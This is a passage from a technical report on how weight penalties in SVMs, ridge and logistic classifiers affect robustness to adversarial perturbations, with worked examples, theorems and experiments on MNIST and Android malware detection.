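The slope of the loss at a training point determines how strongly that point influences the fit. Suppose two points are each at distance 1 from the boundary, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side. With a weight norm of 5, the slope at the misclassified point is $e^5$, or about 148, times the slope at the other, so training concentrates on that point. With a norm of 0.1, the ratio is only 1.1, and the two points count almost equally.

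Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, work out both extremes. When the norm is very large, only misclassified points add much to the loss, and training minimises the total distance by which they are on the wrong side. When the norm is very small, the logistic loss is almost a straight line over the whole data set, and the average loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\tfrac12\|w\|_2\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,d(x_i).$$

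For a given norm, training then maximises the average distance to the boundary, counting misclassified points as negative. The hinge loss behaves in the same way. If the two classes are equally large and their mean inputs are $m_+$ and $m_-$, that average distance is

$$\tfrac12\,\|m_+-m_-\|_2\,\cos\theta ,$$

where θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class means. It is largest when θ is zero. A classifier with θ = 0 and its boundary halfway between the means is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. Very strong regularisation thus turns a linear classifier towards the nearest-centroid direction.

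To check this on images, Tanay and Griffin trained 81 SVMs with different penalties for each pair of MNIST digits. The average distance to the boundary was greatest at strong penalties, the training error was lowest at weak ones, and the test error was lowest in between. At the strongest penalties, some models had very high error because the constant term was badly adjusted and the boundary had moved towards one class.

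### Boundary tilting

When the penalty is weak, the boundary turns away from the nearest-centroid direction. In their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin trace this to directions in which the data hardly vary. Tilting the boundary along such a direction changes very few labels, but it can bring the boundary close to most of the data.

They calculate the effect for normally distributed data with variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the weight vector from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the second direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the first direction joins the class means and the second is perpendicular to it, the cosine formula implies that the same tilt cuts the average distance to the boundary by 84%. The two classifiers would have almost the same test accuracy, but the second would be far easier for an attacker to evade.

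Overfitting can produce a tilt like this. Tanay and Griffin built images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%. A regularised SVM had a training error of 2.2%, and its weights were about 3 degrees away from the line between the class means. Without regularisation, the SVM found a direction that happened to separate even the noise images. Its training error was zero, and its weights were 87 degrees away from that line. Tiny, noise-like perturbations could then change its decision on ordinary images.

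They also varied C on the MNIST 3s and 7s, in factors of ten from 0.00001 to 10. The angle rose from 4 degrees at the smallest C to 83 degrees at the largest, which by the cosine formula means an eightfold drop in average distance. Test error fell as the angle grew up to C = 0.01. Beyond that, both rose, so the SVM at C = 0.01 was more accurate and less tilted than any SVM with a larger C. In that range, stronger regularisation did not reduce accuracy. However, these angles describe the average l2 distance and don't give robust accuracy at a particular budget.

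Robustness can also reasonably be measured by the distance from the boundary to the closest training point, instead of the average distance. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) considers data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the weights converges to that of a maximum-margin classifier, which makes this distance as large as possible. That classifier withstands a larger attack budget than any other linear classifier before it makes its first error on the training set, so by this standard a penalty close to zero is the safest.

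The SVM trained without regularisation on the half-noise images shows how the two standards can conflict. Its boundary was as far as possible from the closest training images, which included the pure-noise ones, but ended up very close to all the rest. The conflict may be slight when the classes are clean and well separated, but a few noisy examples can make it severe.

### An example with two features

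A small example, original to this report, separates the effect of the weights' direction from the effect of their size. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed features with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, where μ = (1, 0.1). In both classes the first feature has variance 0.25, the second has variance 0.0025, and the two are uncorrelated. Both features separate the classes equally well, since their means are two standard deviations from zero, but the second feature's scale is ten times smaller.

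With unlimited training data, ridge regression on the labels +1 and −1 gives weights in the direction

$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu ,$$

where Σ is the matrix of variances within a class and λ is alpha/$n$. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) uses the same form for regularised discriminant analysis, a related classifier, and compares it with $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the direction with the lowest possible error on unmodified data. Ridge adds λ to each variance. Adding 0.01 increases the larger variance by 4% but makes the smaller one five times as large, so the penalty mostly reduces the influence of the second feature.

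For an input from the positive class, the score has mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε lowers it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Robust accuracy is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Clean accuracy is the same expression with ε = 0. At λ = 0 the direction is (4, 40), which gives a mean score of 8, a standard deviation of 2.83 and a norm of 40.2. With a budget of 0.2 the attacker lowers the score by 8.04, slightly more than its mean, so just over half of the attacks succeed.

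| λ | Ridge weights | Angle to the line between means | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.44, 4.44) | 79° | 99.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.01 | (0.68, 1.42) | 59° | 99.1% | 92.8% |
| 0.05 | (0.74, 0.42) | 24° | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.06) | 1° | 97.9% | 94.8% |
| 100 | (0.010, 0.001) | 0° | 97.8% | 94.7% |

A λ of 0.01 nearly doubles robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The weight on the first feature grows, and the improvement comes from the change in the ratio between the two weights. Robust accuracy peaks near λ = 0.055 and then declines slightly, because the boundary uses the second feature less than is optimal for this attack budget. From λ = 1 to λ = 100 the weights shrink by a factor of about 45, but the boundary hardly turns and robust accuracy stays almost the same.

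The benefit also depends on the attacker's budget, ε. The error curves for λ = 0 and λ = 0.05 cross at about ε = 0.06, and below that the unregularised model is more robust.

Now suppose the second feature also has variance 0.25. Both diagonal entries of $\Sigma+\lambda I$ are then equal at every λ, so the weights always point along μ. As λ goes from 0 to 100, the norm of the weights falls from 0.80 to 0.01, but clean accuracy remains 97.8% and robust accuracy 94.6% because the penalty never rotates the boundary. The input gradients of the score shrink eightyfold over the same range, so measuring them alone would wrongly suggest that robustness had improved.

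*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a similar model with two normally distributed classes. It proves that, for a given total variance, an attacker penalised for the l2 size of a perturbation adds the least loss when the variance is the same in every direction. The more unequal the variances, the more an l2 attacker can gain from a direction in which small changes carry a lot of information.

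### When scaling the features undoes the benefit

The penalty turned the boundary in the first version of the example because the less robust feature also had the smaller scale. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as the usual advice for SVMs recommends, removes that difference. Both features then have the same mean and variance, so ridge gives them equal weights at every λ. Converted back to the original features, equal weights are the direction (1, 10), the same as with no penalty at all. Clean accuracy is 99.8% and robust accuracy 49.4% however large λ becomes. (The attacker still has a budget of 0.2 in the original units.)

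Tanay and Griffin found the same problem on MNIST. They normalised each pixel separately, chose the C that gave the best accuracy and reached a test error of 1.2%, lower than without normalisation. But when they converted the weights back to pixels, the angle was about 86 degrees, larger than for any of the SVMs trained on the original pixels. A few pixels at the edge of the image, where the digits rarely vary, dominated the weights. An attacker could change the label by altering those pixels and leaving the digit intact.

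Whitening, which rescales the data to equal variance along its principal directions, was worse still. The angle was almost 90 degrees, and perturbations of about $10^{-18}$ changed the label. Part of this result comes from rounding error, which whitening had amplified into usable features. A minimum-variance threshold would prevent that. Tanay and Griffin conclude that an l2 penalty helps only when it acts directly on the pixel values. More generally, the penalty must measure the weights on a scale that matches the attacker's budget.

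### Overfitted and useful directions

Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks have the kind of tilt that overfitting causes, because the perturbations that fool these networks also look like noise. If so, suitable regularisation could remove the tilt without reducing accuracy. They presented this as a hypothesis, and their evidence came from linear classifiers.

The two-feature example shows that a boundary can tilt without any overfitting. At λ = 0 the classifier has unlimited data and the best possible clean accuracy, yet its weight vector is 79 degrees from the line between the means. It uses the second feature because that feature is informative. Regularisation makes the model more robust by reducing its use of that information, which lowers clean accuracy.

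An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* suggests that this happens in real networks. The researchers perturbed each CIFAR-10 image so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. Most of these labels would look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on the altered images classified 63.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and about 10% for guessing. The patterns the attack added must therefore carry information about the true classes, so overfitting can't fully explain adversarial examples.

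### Directions the training data never use

Shrinking the weights in some directions loses nothing useful. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study training inputs with $d$ features that vary in only $d-\ell$ directions and are zero in the other $\ell$. The loss has no gradient with respect to the first-layer weights in those $\ell$ directions, so without a penalty these weights keep their random starting values throughout training. They don't affect test inputs of the same kind, but an attacker can use them.

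The size of the score's input gradient in the unused directions depends on the fraction of unused directions, $\ell/d$, and the fraction of hidden units that are active for the input, $k/m$. With high probability it is between $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ and $\sqrt{2k\ell/(md)}$. If both fractions are one half, the range is 0.35 to 0.71, however many features there are. A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial input, so Melamed and colleagues prove separately that one exists when the unused directions sufficiently outnumber the hidden units. A single direction works against every input, and the size of the change it requires is proportional to the score.

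An l2 penalty shrinks the leftover weights at every step. After $T$ steps with learning rate η, it has multiplied the upper bound on this gradient by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. The training loss maintains the weights in the directions that the data use, while the other weights only decay. The penalty therefore changes the ratio between them and turns the boundary, as ridge did with the two features.

The theorem covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and data with exactly zero variance in the unused directions. Real images come close to that condition but don't meet it. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance. In small experiments with two and three input features, where all the layers were trained, an l2 penalty visibly moved the boundary away from the data in the unused direction.

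The penalty has the same effect on the leftover weights as starting training with smaller ones. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, on MNIST images projected onto 32 directions. The smaller weights meant that attacks in the unused directions needed larger perturbations to succeed, but they made almost no difference to attacks restricted to those 32 directions.

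## When a weight penalty equals protection against perturbation

For a linear SVM, adding a weight penalty can be exactly equivalent to training against an attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved this in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* for training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. However, the attacker in their theorem moves the training points and has one perturbation budget for all of them together, whereas an attacker trying to evade a trained classifier has a separate budget for each test input.

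### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the attacker moves each training point $x_i$ by some $\delta_i$, and the sizes of these moves add up to at most $c$. Training against the worst such attack is then the same as adding $c$ times the dual norm of the weights to the ordinary hinge loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_p\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,g(x_i+\delta_i)\big)=\min_{w,b}\;\Big\{c\,\|w\|_q+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,g(x_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

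The proof fixes any weights $w$ and constant $b$ and shows that the attacker can raise the summed loss by $c\|w\|_q$ and no more.

- **No more than this.** Moving a point by a distance $s$ lowers its score by at most $s\|w\|_q$, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls. Over all points, the loss therefore rises by at most $c\|w\|_q$.
- **No less than this.** Since the data are not separable, the classifier gets at least one training point wrong. The hinge loss of that point is already positive, so any further drop in its score adds the same amount to the loss. An attacker who spends the whole budget on that point raises the loss by exactly $c\|w\|_q$.

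The worst-case loss and the penalised loss are therefore equal for every choice of $w$ and $b$, so the same weights minimise both.

For the classifier with weights (3, 4) and an l2 budget of 1, the attacker can lower a point's score $y\,g(x)$ by up to 5. If a misclassified point has a score of -1, this raises its hinge loss from 2 to 7. The same attack on a correctly classified point with a score of 10 would leave the score at 5 and the loss at zero. So the worst attack in the theorem can push a misclassified point further onto the wrong side without changing any predicted label, even though an evader's only aim is to change labels.

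Xu and colleagues also prove the result for other constraints, including one where the attacker can move only a single training point, by up to $c$. The penalty is the same because concentrating the shared budget on one point was already an optimal attack.

### The budget that C implies

The theorem uses the norm of the weights, while a standard SVM penalises half the squared norm. To convert, divide the SVM objective by C, which turns the penalty into $\|w\|_2^2/(2C)$ with gradient $w/C$. The gradient of $c\|w\|_2$ is $c\,w/\|w\|_2$. The two gradients are equal at the SVM's solution if

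$$c=\frac{\|w\|_2}{C}.$$

Both objectives are convex, so the same weights minimise both. For example, an SVM with C = 0.1 and a fitted norm of 1 has an implied budget of 10. The formula uses the fitted norm, so the budget can be calculated only after training.

Lowering C raises the implied budget, but only up to a limit. If C is so small that every training point lies inside the margin, every coefficient in the dual problem equals C, and the weights are $C\sum_i y_i x_i$. With two equally large classes, dividing the norm of these weights by C gives

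$$c=\frac{n}{2}\,\|m_+-m_-\|_2 ,$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the class means. C has cancelled out, so lowering it further shrinks the weights without adding protection. An attacker with this budget could move every point half the distance between the class means and make the means coincide.

One classifier can also correspond to a range of budgets. For the two training points at +1 and −1, every C from 0.5 upwards gives the same SVM, with a weight of 1, but the formula gives a budget of $c=2$ at C = 0.5 and $c=0.002$ at C = 500. The implied budget is therefore a poor measure of a particular classifier's robustness.

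### The counterpart for ridge regression

El Ghaoui and Lebret had established a link between robustness and regularisation for least-squares regression in 1997. In the version where only the inputs are uncertain, the attacker adds a matrix $\Delta$ to the training inputs $X$, and the squares of all its entries sum to at most $\rho^2$. With centred data,

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2=\|y-Xw\|_2+\rho\,\|w\|_2 .$$

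By the triangle inequality, the error can't exceed the right-hand side. The attacker reaches that value by moving each point along $w$ in proportion to its residual (the label minus the prediction).

Ridge regression squares both terms on the right. If $r$ is the vector of residuals at the ridge solution, comparing gradients as before gives

$$\rho=\frac{\alpha\,\|w\|_2}{\|r\|_2}.$$

Suppose we fit a ridge classifier to 1,000 points with alpha = 10 and get a weight norm of 1 and a typical residual of 0.5. The residual norm is then about 15.8 and $\rho$ is about 0.63, which is enough to move every point by 0.02.

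For a classifier, part of this protection is wasted. Squared error penalises a positive example for scoring above 1, so a score of 3 leaves a residual of −2. The worst attack on this example raises its score further, but an evader would want to lower it.

The penalty also depends on how the attacker must divide the budget. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compare two other constraints. Limiting the total change to each feature across the training set adds an l1 penalty to the unsquared error, which is the square-root lasso. Limiting the change to each training point instead gives adversarial training.

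### A shared budget is much smaller than an evader's

With 1,000 training points and $c=10$, the attacker in the theorem may move one point by 10 or all 1,000 by 0.01 each. An evader with $\varepsilon=0.1$ can move each of 1,000 test inputs by 0.1, a total of 100.

The average budget per training point is $c/n=\lambda\|w\|_2$, since $\lambda=1/(nC)$. If $C$ stays fixed and the weight norm converges as the training set grows, this average falls in proportion to $1/n$, whereas the evader's budget does not depend on $n$.

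Xu and colleagues deliberately chose a shared budget because they considered the per-point budgets of earlier robust classifiers too conservative. Per-point budgets assume that all points suffer their worst perturbation at once. This is a good objection for measurement noise, and they cite work by Trafalis and Gilbert in which an ordinary regularised classifier often outperformed one with per-point budgets when the disturbance was neutral noise. But evaders can perturb all their inputs in the worst direction at once. For a linear classifier, that direction is the same for every input of a given class.

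The two kinds of budget are easy to confuse. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) states the constraint on the sum correctly in its introduction, but its abstract describes an adversary who can move each training and test point within a ball of fixed radius.

A small weight norm does give some protection against an evader. A misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1, and a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ raises the hinge loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. On any set of inputs, the robust error therefore satisfies

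$$R(\varepsilon)\le \text{average hinge loss}+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q .$$

If the average hinge loss on the test inputs is 0.05 and the norm is 1, an evader with a budget of 0.1 can cause an error of at most 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 15%. Shrinking the weights lowers the norm but eventually raises the hinge loss. As all the scores approach zero, the average hinge loss approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless.

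### Giving every point its own budget

To prepare for an evader, we can train on the worst perturbation of each point separately. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ lowers $y_i\,g(x_i)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, so the robust hinge loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_i\,g(x_i)+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q\big).$$

The norm is now inside the hinge loss. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same form holds for any convex loss that doesn't increase with $y\,g(x)$, including the logistic loss.

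The position of the norm matters in practice. The table shows three training points under weights (3, 4) and an l2 budget of 0.2, and again with the weights and the constant doubled. A negative distance means the point is on the wrong side of the boundary.

| $y\,g(x)$ | Distance from boundary | Ordinary hinge loss | Robust hinge loss | Robust loss after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
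| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Doubling the weights removes the loss on the point at distance 0.3, which is beyond the attacker's reach, and raises the loss on the misclassified point, which is within it. A penalty outside the hinge with the same total budget, $c=3\times0.2=0.6$, adds 3 to the loss at the original weights and 6 after doubling, wherever the points are.

We can also write the robust hinge loss using the signed distance $d(x)$ from the boundary, measured in the attacker's norm:

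$$\max\big(0,\;1-\|w\|_q\,(y_i\,d(x_i)-\varepsilon)\big).$$

This is the ordinary hinge loss with $\varepsilon$ subtracted from every distance. Large weights add no loss on points far enough from the boundary, so training can push as many points as possible beyond the attacker's reach. A penalty outside the hinge affects these distances only indirectly, by changing their scale in the loss.

A large enough weight penalty accounts for an evader who can move each point by up to $\varepsilon$. The sum of the robust hinge losses is at most the sum of the ordinary ones plus $n\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, so adding a penalty $c\|w\|_q$ with $c=n\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound on the robust loss. For a standard SVM and an l2 attacker, this means choosing C so that $\lambda\|w\|_2=\varepsilon$. The bound is exact only if every point's hinge loss is already positive or about to become positive. If most points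 are far from the boundary, the penalty is much too large.

### When the training data are separable

The proof relies on a misclassified training point. If the classes are separable, some classifiers make no training errors, and Xu and colleagues note that the penalised loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

For the points at +1 and −1, with $c=0.5$ and no constant, the penalised loss is smallest at a weight of 1, where the worst-case loss is 0.5. At a weight of 2, the attacker can lower one score from 2 to 1, where the loss is still zero. Any weight of 2 or more is therefore optimal against this attacker, but the penalty gives a weight of 1. The boundary is at zero either way, so the discrepancy does not affect robustness in this example.

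With more features, many boundaries may reach a worst-case loss of zero. Under the per-point loss, any boundary more than $\varepsilon$ from every training point does so once the weights are large enough. Adding a vanishingly small penalty selects the classifier with the smallest norm among them. Zero loss requires every distance to be at least $\varepsilon+1/\|w\|_q$, so the smallest norm belongs to the boundary with the largest minimum distance, which is the maximum-margin boundary. This holds for any $\varepsilon$ smaller than the margin, so training against such perturbations gives the same boundary as training without an attacker, with a vanishing penalty in both cases.

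### Matching the penalty to the attacker's norm

The theorem pairs each attack norm with the penalty in its dual norm. An l2 penalty corresponds to l2 perturbations, an l1 penalty to l-infinity perturbations, and an l-infinity penalty to l1 perturbations.

These penalties produce very different weights. An l1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves an l-infinity attacker fewer features to exploit. An l-infinity penalty depends only on the largest weight, so it evens out the weights and no single feature is worth much to the attacker. (Malware classifiers with bounded weights use this idea.)

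Suppose two equally common classes have 101 uncorrelated, normally distributed features, each with variance 0.25. The class means are $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, where the first entry of μ is 1 and the other 100 are 0.1. With unlimited data, we fit a regression to the labels +1 and −1 with three different penalties on the mean squared error. Any l2 penalty gives weights proportional to μ, because all the variances are equal. An l1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 keeps only the first feature, while an l-infinity penalty with a coefficient of 1 makes all the weights equal. The accuracies are:

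| Penalty | No attack | l2, ε = 0.2 | l-infinity, ε = 0.2 | l1, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 38.9% | 92.1% |
| l1 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| l-infinity | 98.6% | 96.3% | 3.4% | 97.7% |

Each penalty is the best of the three against the attack it matches. The l2-penalised classifier is almost unaffected by the l2 attack but does worse than guessing under the l-infinity attack, because the attacker can shift all the weak features past zero at once. Making the l2 penalty stronger doesn't help, since the direction of the weights stays the same.

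An l2 penalty still limits the effect of an l-infinity attack to some extent, because the l1 norm of $d$ weights is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times their l2 norm. Ribeiro and colleagues study regression models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible l2 norm. Their upper bound on the extra error under l-infinity attacks also grows with the square root of the number of features.

The attacker may also find some features easier to change than others. If the cost of an attack depends on each change divided by a scale $s_j$, the matching penalty is

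$$c\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j s_j^2\,w_j^2}.$$

Dividing every feature by its standard deviation before training produces this penalty, with the standard deviations as the scales. It amounts to assuming that the attacker can change highly variable features more. In the earlier two-feature example, this assumption was wrong, and standardisation removed all the benefit of the penalty. For natural noise, the assumption may be reasonable. Xu and colleagues suggest checking it by splitting the training data in half, treating one half as a perturbed copy of the other, and choosing the norm and penalty strength from the differences.

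### Adversarially trained linear regression

Per-point budgets are easiest to study in linear regression. An attacker can shift each prediction by $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$ in either direction and will choose the direction that increases the error. The adversarial training problem therefore becomes

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q\big)^2 .$$

This closed form removes the need to search for attacks during training, and the problem is convex. Expanding the square gives the mean squared error plus two penalties:

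$$2\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-w\cdot x_i|\;+\;\varepsilon^2\|w\|_q^2 .$$

For an l2 attacker, the last term is a ridge penalty. The other term penalises the unsquared norm in proportion to the average residual, so regularisation weakens as the model's fit improves. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, under l-infinity attacks, this makes it possible to choose a good ε for clean prediction without knowing how noisy the labels are. The lasso, which adds an l1 penalty to the squared error, requires knowing the noise level for the corresponding guarantee.

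They compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables such as age, blood pressure and body mass index. As they varied ε, the coefficients from l-infinity adversarial training followed almost the same paths as those of the lasso, including the exact zeros. Training against l2 attacks resembled ridge regression. They also prove that the adversarial and penalised solutions coincide for matched penalty strengths if the features are centred, the labels are positive and the weights are small enough. This result doesn't cover classifiers, whose labels are +1 and −1, but they show that the solutions are approximately the same when the features are symmetrically distributed around zero.

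The methods differ when regularisation is very strong. Ridge coefficients shrink gradually and never quite reach zero. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the coefficients trained against l2 attacks all collapsed to zero at a budget of about 0.3. The 2023 paper gives the exact threshold: the best weights are zero if and only if

$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{\|X^\top y\|_p}{\|y\|_1}.$$

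For labels +1 and −1 and classes of equal size, the right-hand side is half the distance between the class means. Under l2, this is also the largest average budget per point that an SVM's C can imply. In both problems, an attacker with that budget can make the class means equal.

Ridge regression and training against l2 attacks also differ when the attack budget is small and there are more features than training points. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly. Ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest l2 norm as its penalty goes to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that training against l2 attacks gives exactly that solution for every budget up to a positive threshold, which they can calculate from the data.

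A single training point shows why the change is abrupt. If the point has l2 norm 1 and label 1, and $a$ is the weight in its direction, the adversarial loss is $(|1-a|+\varepsilon a)^2$ for positive $a$. When $\varepsilon$ is below 1, raising $a$ reduces the error faster than it helps the attacker until $a$ reaches 1, so the best choice is $a = 1$. When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the best choice is $a = 0$. Ridge regression gives $a = 1/(1+\alpha)$, which changes smoothly with $\alpha$. In simulations with 60 points and 200 features, the training error under adversarial training also dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while under ridge it approached zero gradually.

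Below the threshold, adversarial training therefore adds no robustness beyond what a vanishing ridge penalty provides. In the simulations, the training budget that worked best sometimes differed from the attack budget used in the test, so matching the training budget to the expected attack is not always best.

### Perturbations in a kernel's feature space

The theorem of Xu and colleagues also applies to kernel SVMs, but the attacker then moves points in the kernel's feature space. To relate this to changes in the input, we need the distance between two inputs in that space. For the RBF kernel, the squared distance is

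$$2-2\exp\big(-\gamma\,\|x-x'\|_2^2\big).$$

An l2 change of 1 in the input moves a point by 0.14 in feature space when γ = 0.01 and by 1.12 when γ = 1. A given feature-space budget therefore covers much smaller input changes when the kernel is narrow.

The RBF kernel can separate any training set in which no input appears with both labels, and for such data the penalty is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Most positions near a point in feature space also correspond to no actual input, so the theorem also covers attacks that nobody could carry out. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) say that training methods based on this bound are often too conservative.

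Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extend the closed form for linear regression to kernels and give each point its own feature-space budget τ. The loss for a point is $(|y-f(x)|+\tau\|f\|)^2$, where $\|f\|$ is the norm that kernel ridge regression penalises. They prove that this is at least as large as the loss under any input perturbation that moves the point by at most τ in feature space. For an RBF kernel with γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the distance formula gives a covered l2 radius of 0.71. (Their published formula uses τ where the calculation requires τ², which would overstate the radius as 2.26.)

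They tested the method on Abalone, a standard regression data set. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in the labels that the model explains. A negative $R^2$ means the model does worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | l2, ε = 0.1 | l-infinity, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
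| Feature-space budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Training on l2 input attacks | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

The smaller feature-space budget improved robustness with almost no loss of performance on unmodified data. However, Ribeiro and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation, which doesn't take attacks into account, so a stronger penalty might have made ridge more robust and reduced the difference. Training on input attacks barely improved on ridge, even against the type of attack used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. If so, the weak result may be due to the difficulty of training on input attacks rather than the choice of budget.

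Yadav and colleagues return to perturbations of the input itself. They approximate the effect of a small attack by the input gradient and train a kernel classifier on

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell(x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_q\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the score and $\ell$ is the logistic loss. The gradient of a kernel classifier varies from place to place, so the new term penalises steepness at the training points, whereas $\|f\|$ measures the function as a whole. For a linear classifier, the gradient is $w$ everywhere and the term becomes $n\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, the same penalty that covers a per-point budget in the SVM. It is conservative for the same reason, since it also penalises the gradient at points that are already safe.

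This training made the Gaussian-kernel classifiers more robust to l-infinity attacks. In separate tests, the ordinary ridge penalty λ had little effect on robustness until it was very large, when it improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

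## Experiments with support vector machines, ridge and logistic classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested the claim on linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel, logistic regression and ridge classifiers. They trained each algorithm once with a weak penalty and once with a strong one, then attacked both models with full knowledge of them. The tasks were distinguishing handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting malicious Android apps. On both tasks, the strongly regularised models were more robust to small attacks, but the size of the benefit varied greatly with the algorithm and the attack budget.

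### Handwritten digits

In each of ten repetitions, Demontis and colleagues drew 5,900 MNIST images of 8s and 9s for training and 1,000 for testing. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the attack altered digits of both classes within l2 budgets from 0 to 5. A budget of 1 spread evenly over all 784 pixels changes each pixel by 1/28, or about 9 of the 255 brightness steps. The table gives the average test error, with the weak setting first in each pair.

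| Classifier | Settings | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100, 0.01 | 3%, 2% | 96%, 19% | 100%, 79% |
| Logistic regression | C = 10, 1 | 2%, 2% | 89%, 60% | 100%, 98% |
| Ridge classifier | alpha = 1, 10 | 3%, 3% | 100%, 83% | 100%, 100% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | C = 100, 1 | 1%, 1% | 17%, 10% | 81%, 66% |

At ε = 5 the error was 100% for every model.

At C = 100, about 96% of the digits were within 1 of the linear SVM's boundary or already on the wrong side. At C = 0.01 only 19% were, and about a fifth of the digits were more than 2 away. Demontis and colleagues also printed two digits with the smallest change that fooled each SVM. For the linear SVM, lowering C from 100 to 0.01 raised the required change from 0.45 to 1.7 for one digit and from 0.95 to 2.35 for the other. With an RBF kernel, the stronger penalty raised it only from 0.85 to 1.1 and from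 2.65 to 2.9.

Rescaling the weights doesn't change any predicted labels, so the stronger penalty must have moved the boundary. The attack targeted both classes, so the boundary probably turned rather than shifting towards one of them. Demontis and colleagues didn't measure its angle, but the boundaries of the SVMs that Tanay and Griffin trained on 3s and 7s turned this way as C fell.

In the rounded figures, none of the strong settings raised clean error by a full percentage point, and the linear SVM's error fell from 3% to 2%. The linear SVM also gained the most robustness, but its two settings were by far the furthest apart. For ridge, even alpha = 10 is a light penalty with this many images. By the shrinkage formula, it leaves 37% of the weight along a direction where the training data have a variance of 0.001, compared with 86% at alpha = 1. A larger alpha might have protected the ridge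 classifier much better, but the experiment didn't include one.

The choice of kernel mattered about as much as the choice of C. The RBF SVM at its weak setting had errors of 17% and 81% at the two budgets, almost the same as the linear SVM at its strong setting. However, the RBF errors in the table may be too low, because the gradient search can miss successful attacks on a nonlinear model.

To check that the differences didn't depend on which images they had drawn, Demontis and colleagues ran a two-sided binomial test for each algorithm at ε = 1. The test counts the repetitions in which the weakly regularised model had the higher error. Every p-value was below 0.01. With ten repetitions, nine results in the same direction give a p-value of about 0.02 and ten give 0.002, so the weakly regularised model must have done worse every time. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect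 on this task, but the test doesn't measure the effect's size. The repetitions also reuse the same pool of digits, so they are less independent than ten separate data sets would be.

### Android malware

The second task used data from Drebin, an Android malware detector light enough to run on a phone. As Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) describe in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Drebin extracts strings from two of an app's files without running the app. These include requested permissions from the manifest, which declares the app's components and needs, and suspicious system calls and network addresses from the compiled code. Each string becomes a feature with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a linear SVM classifies the resulting list.

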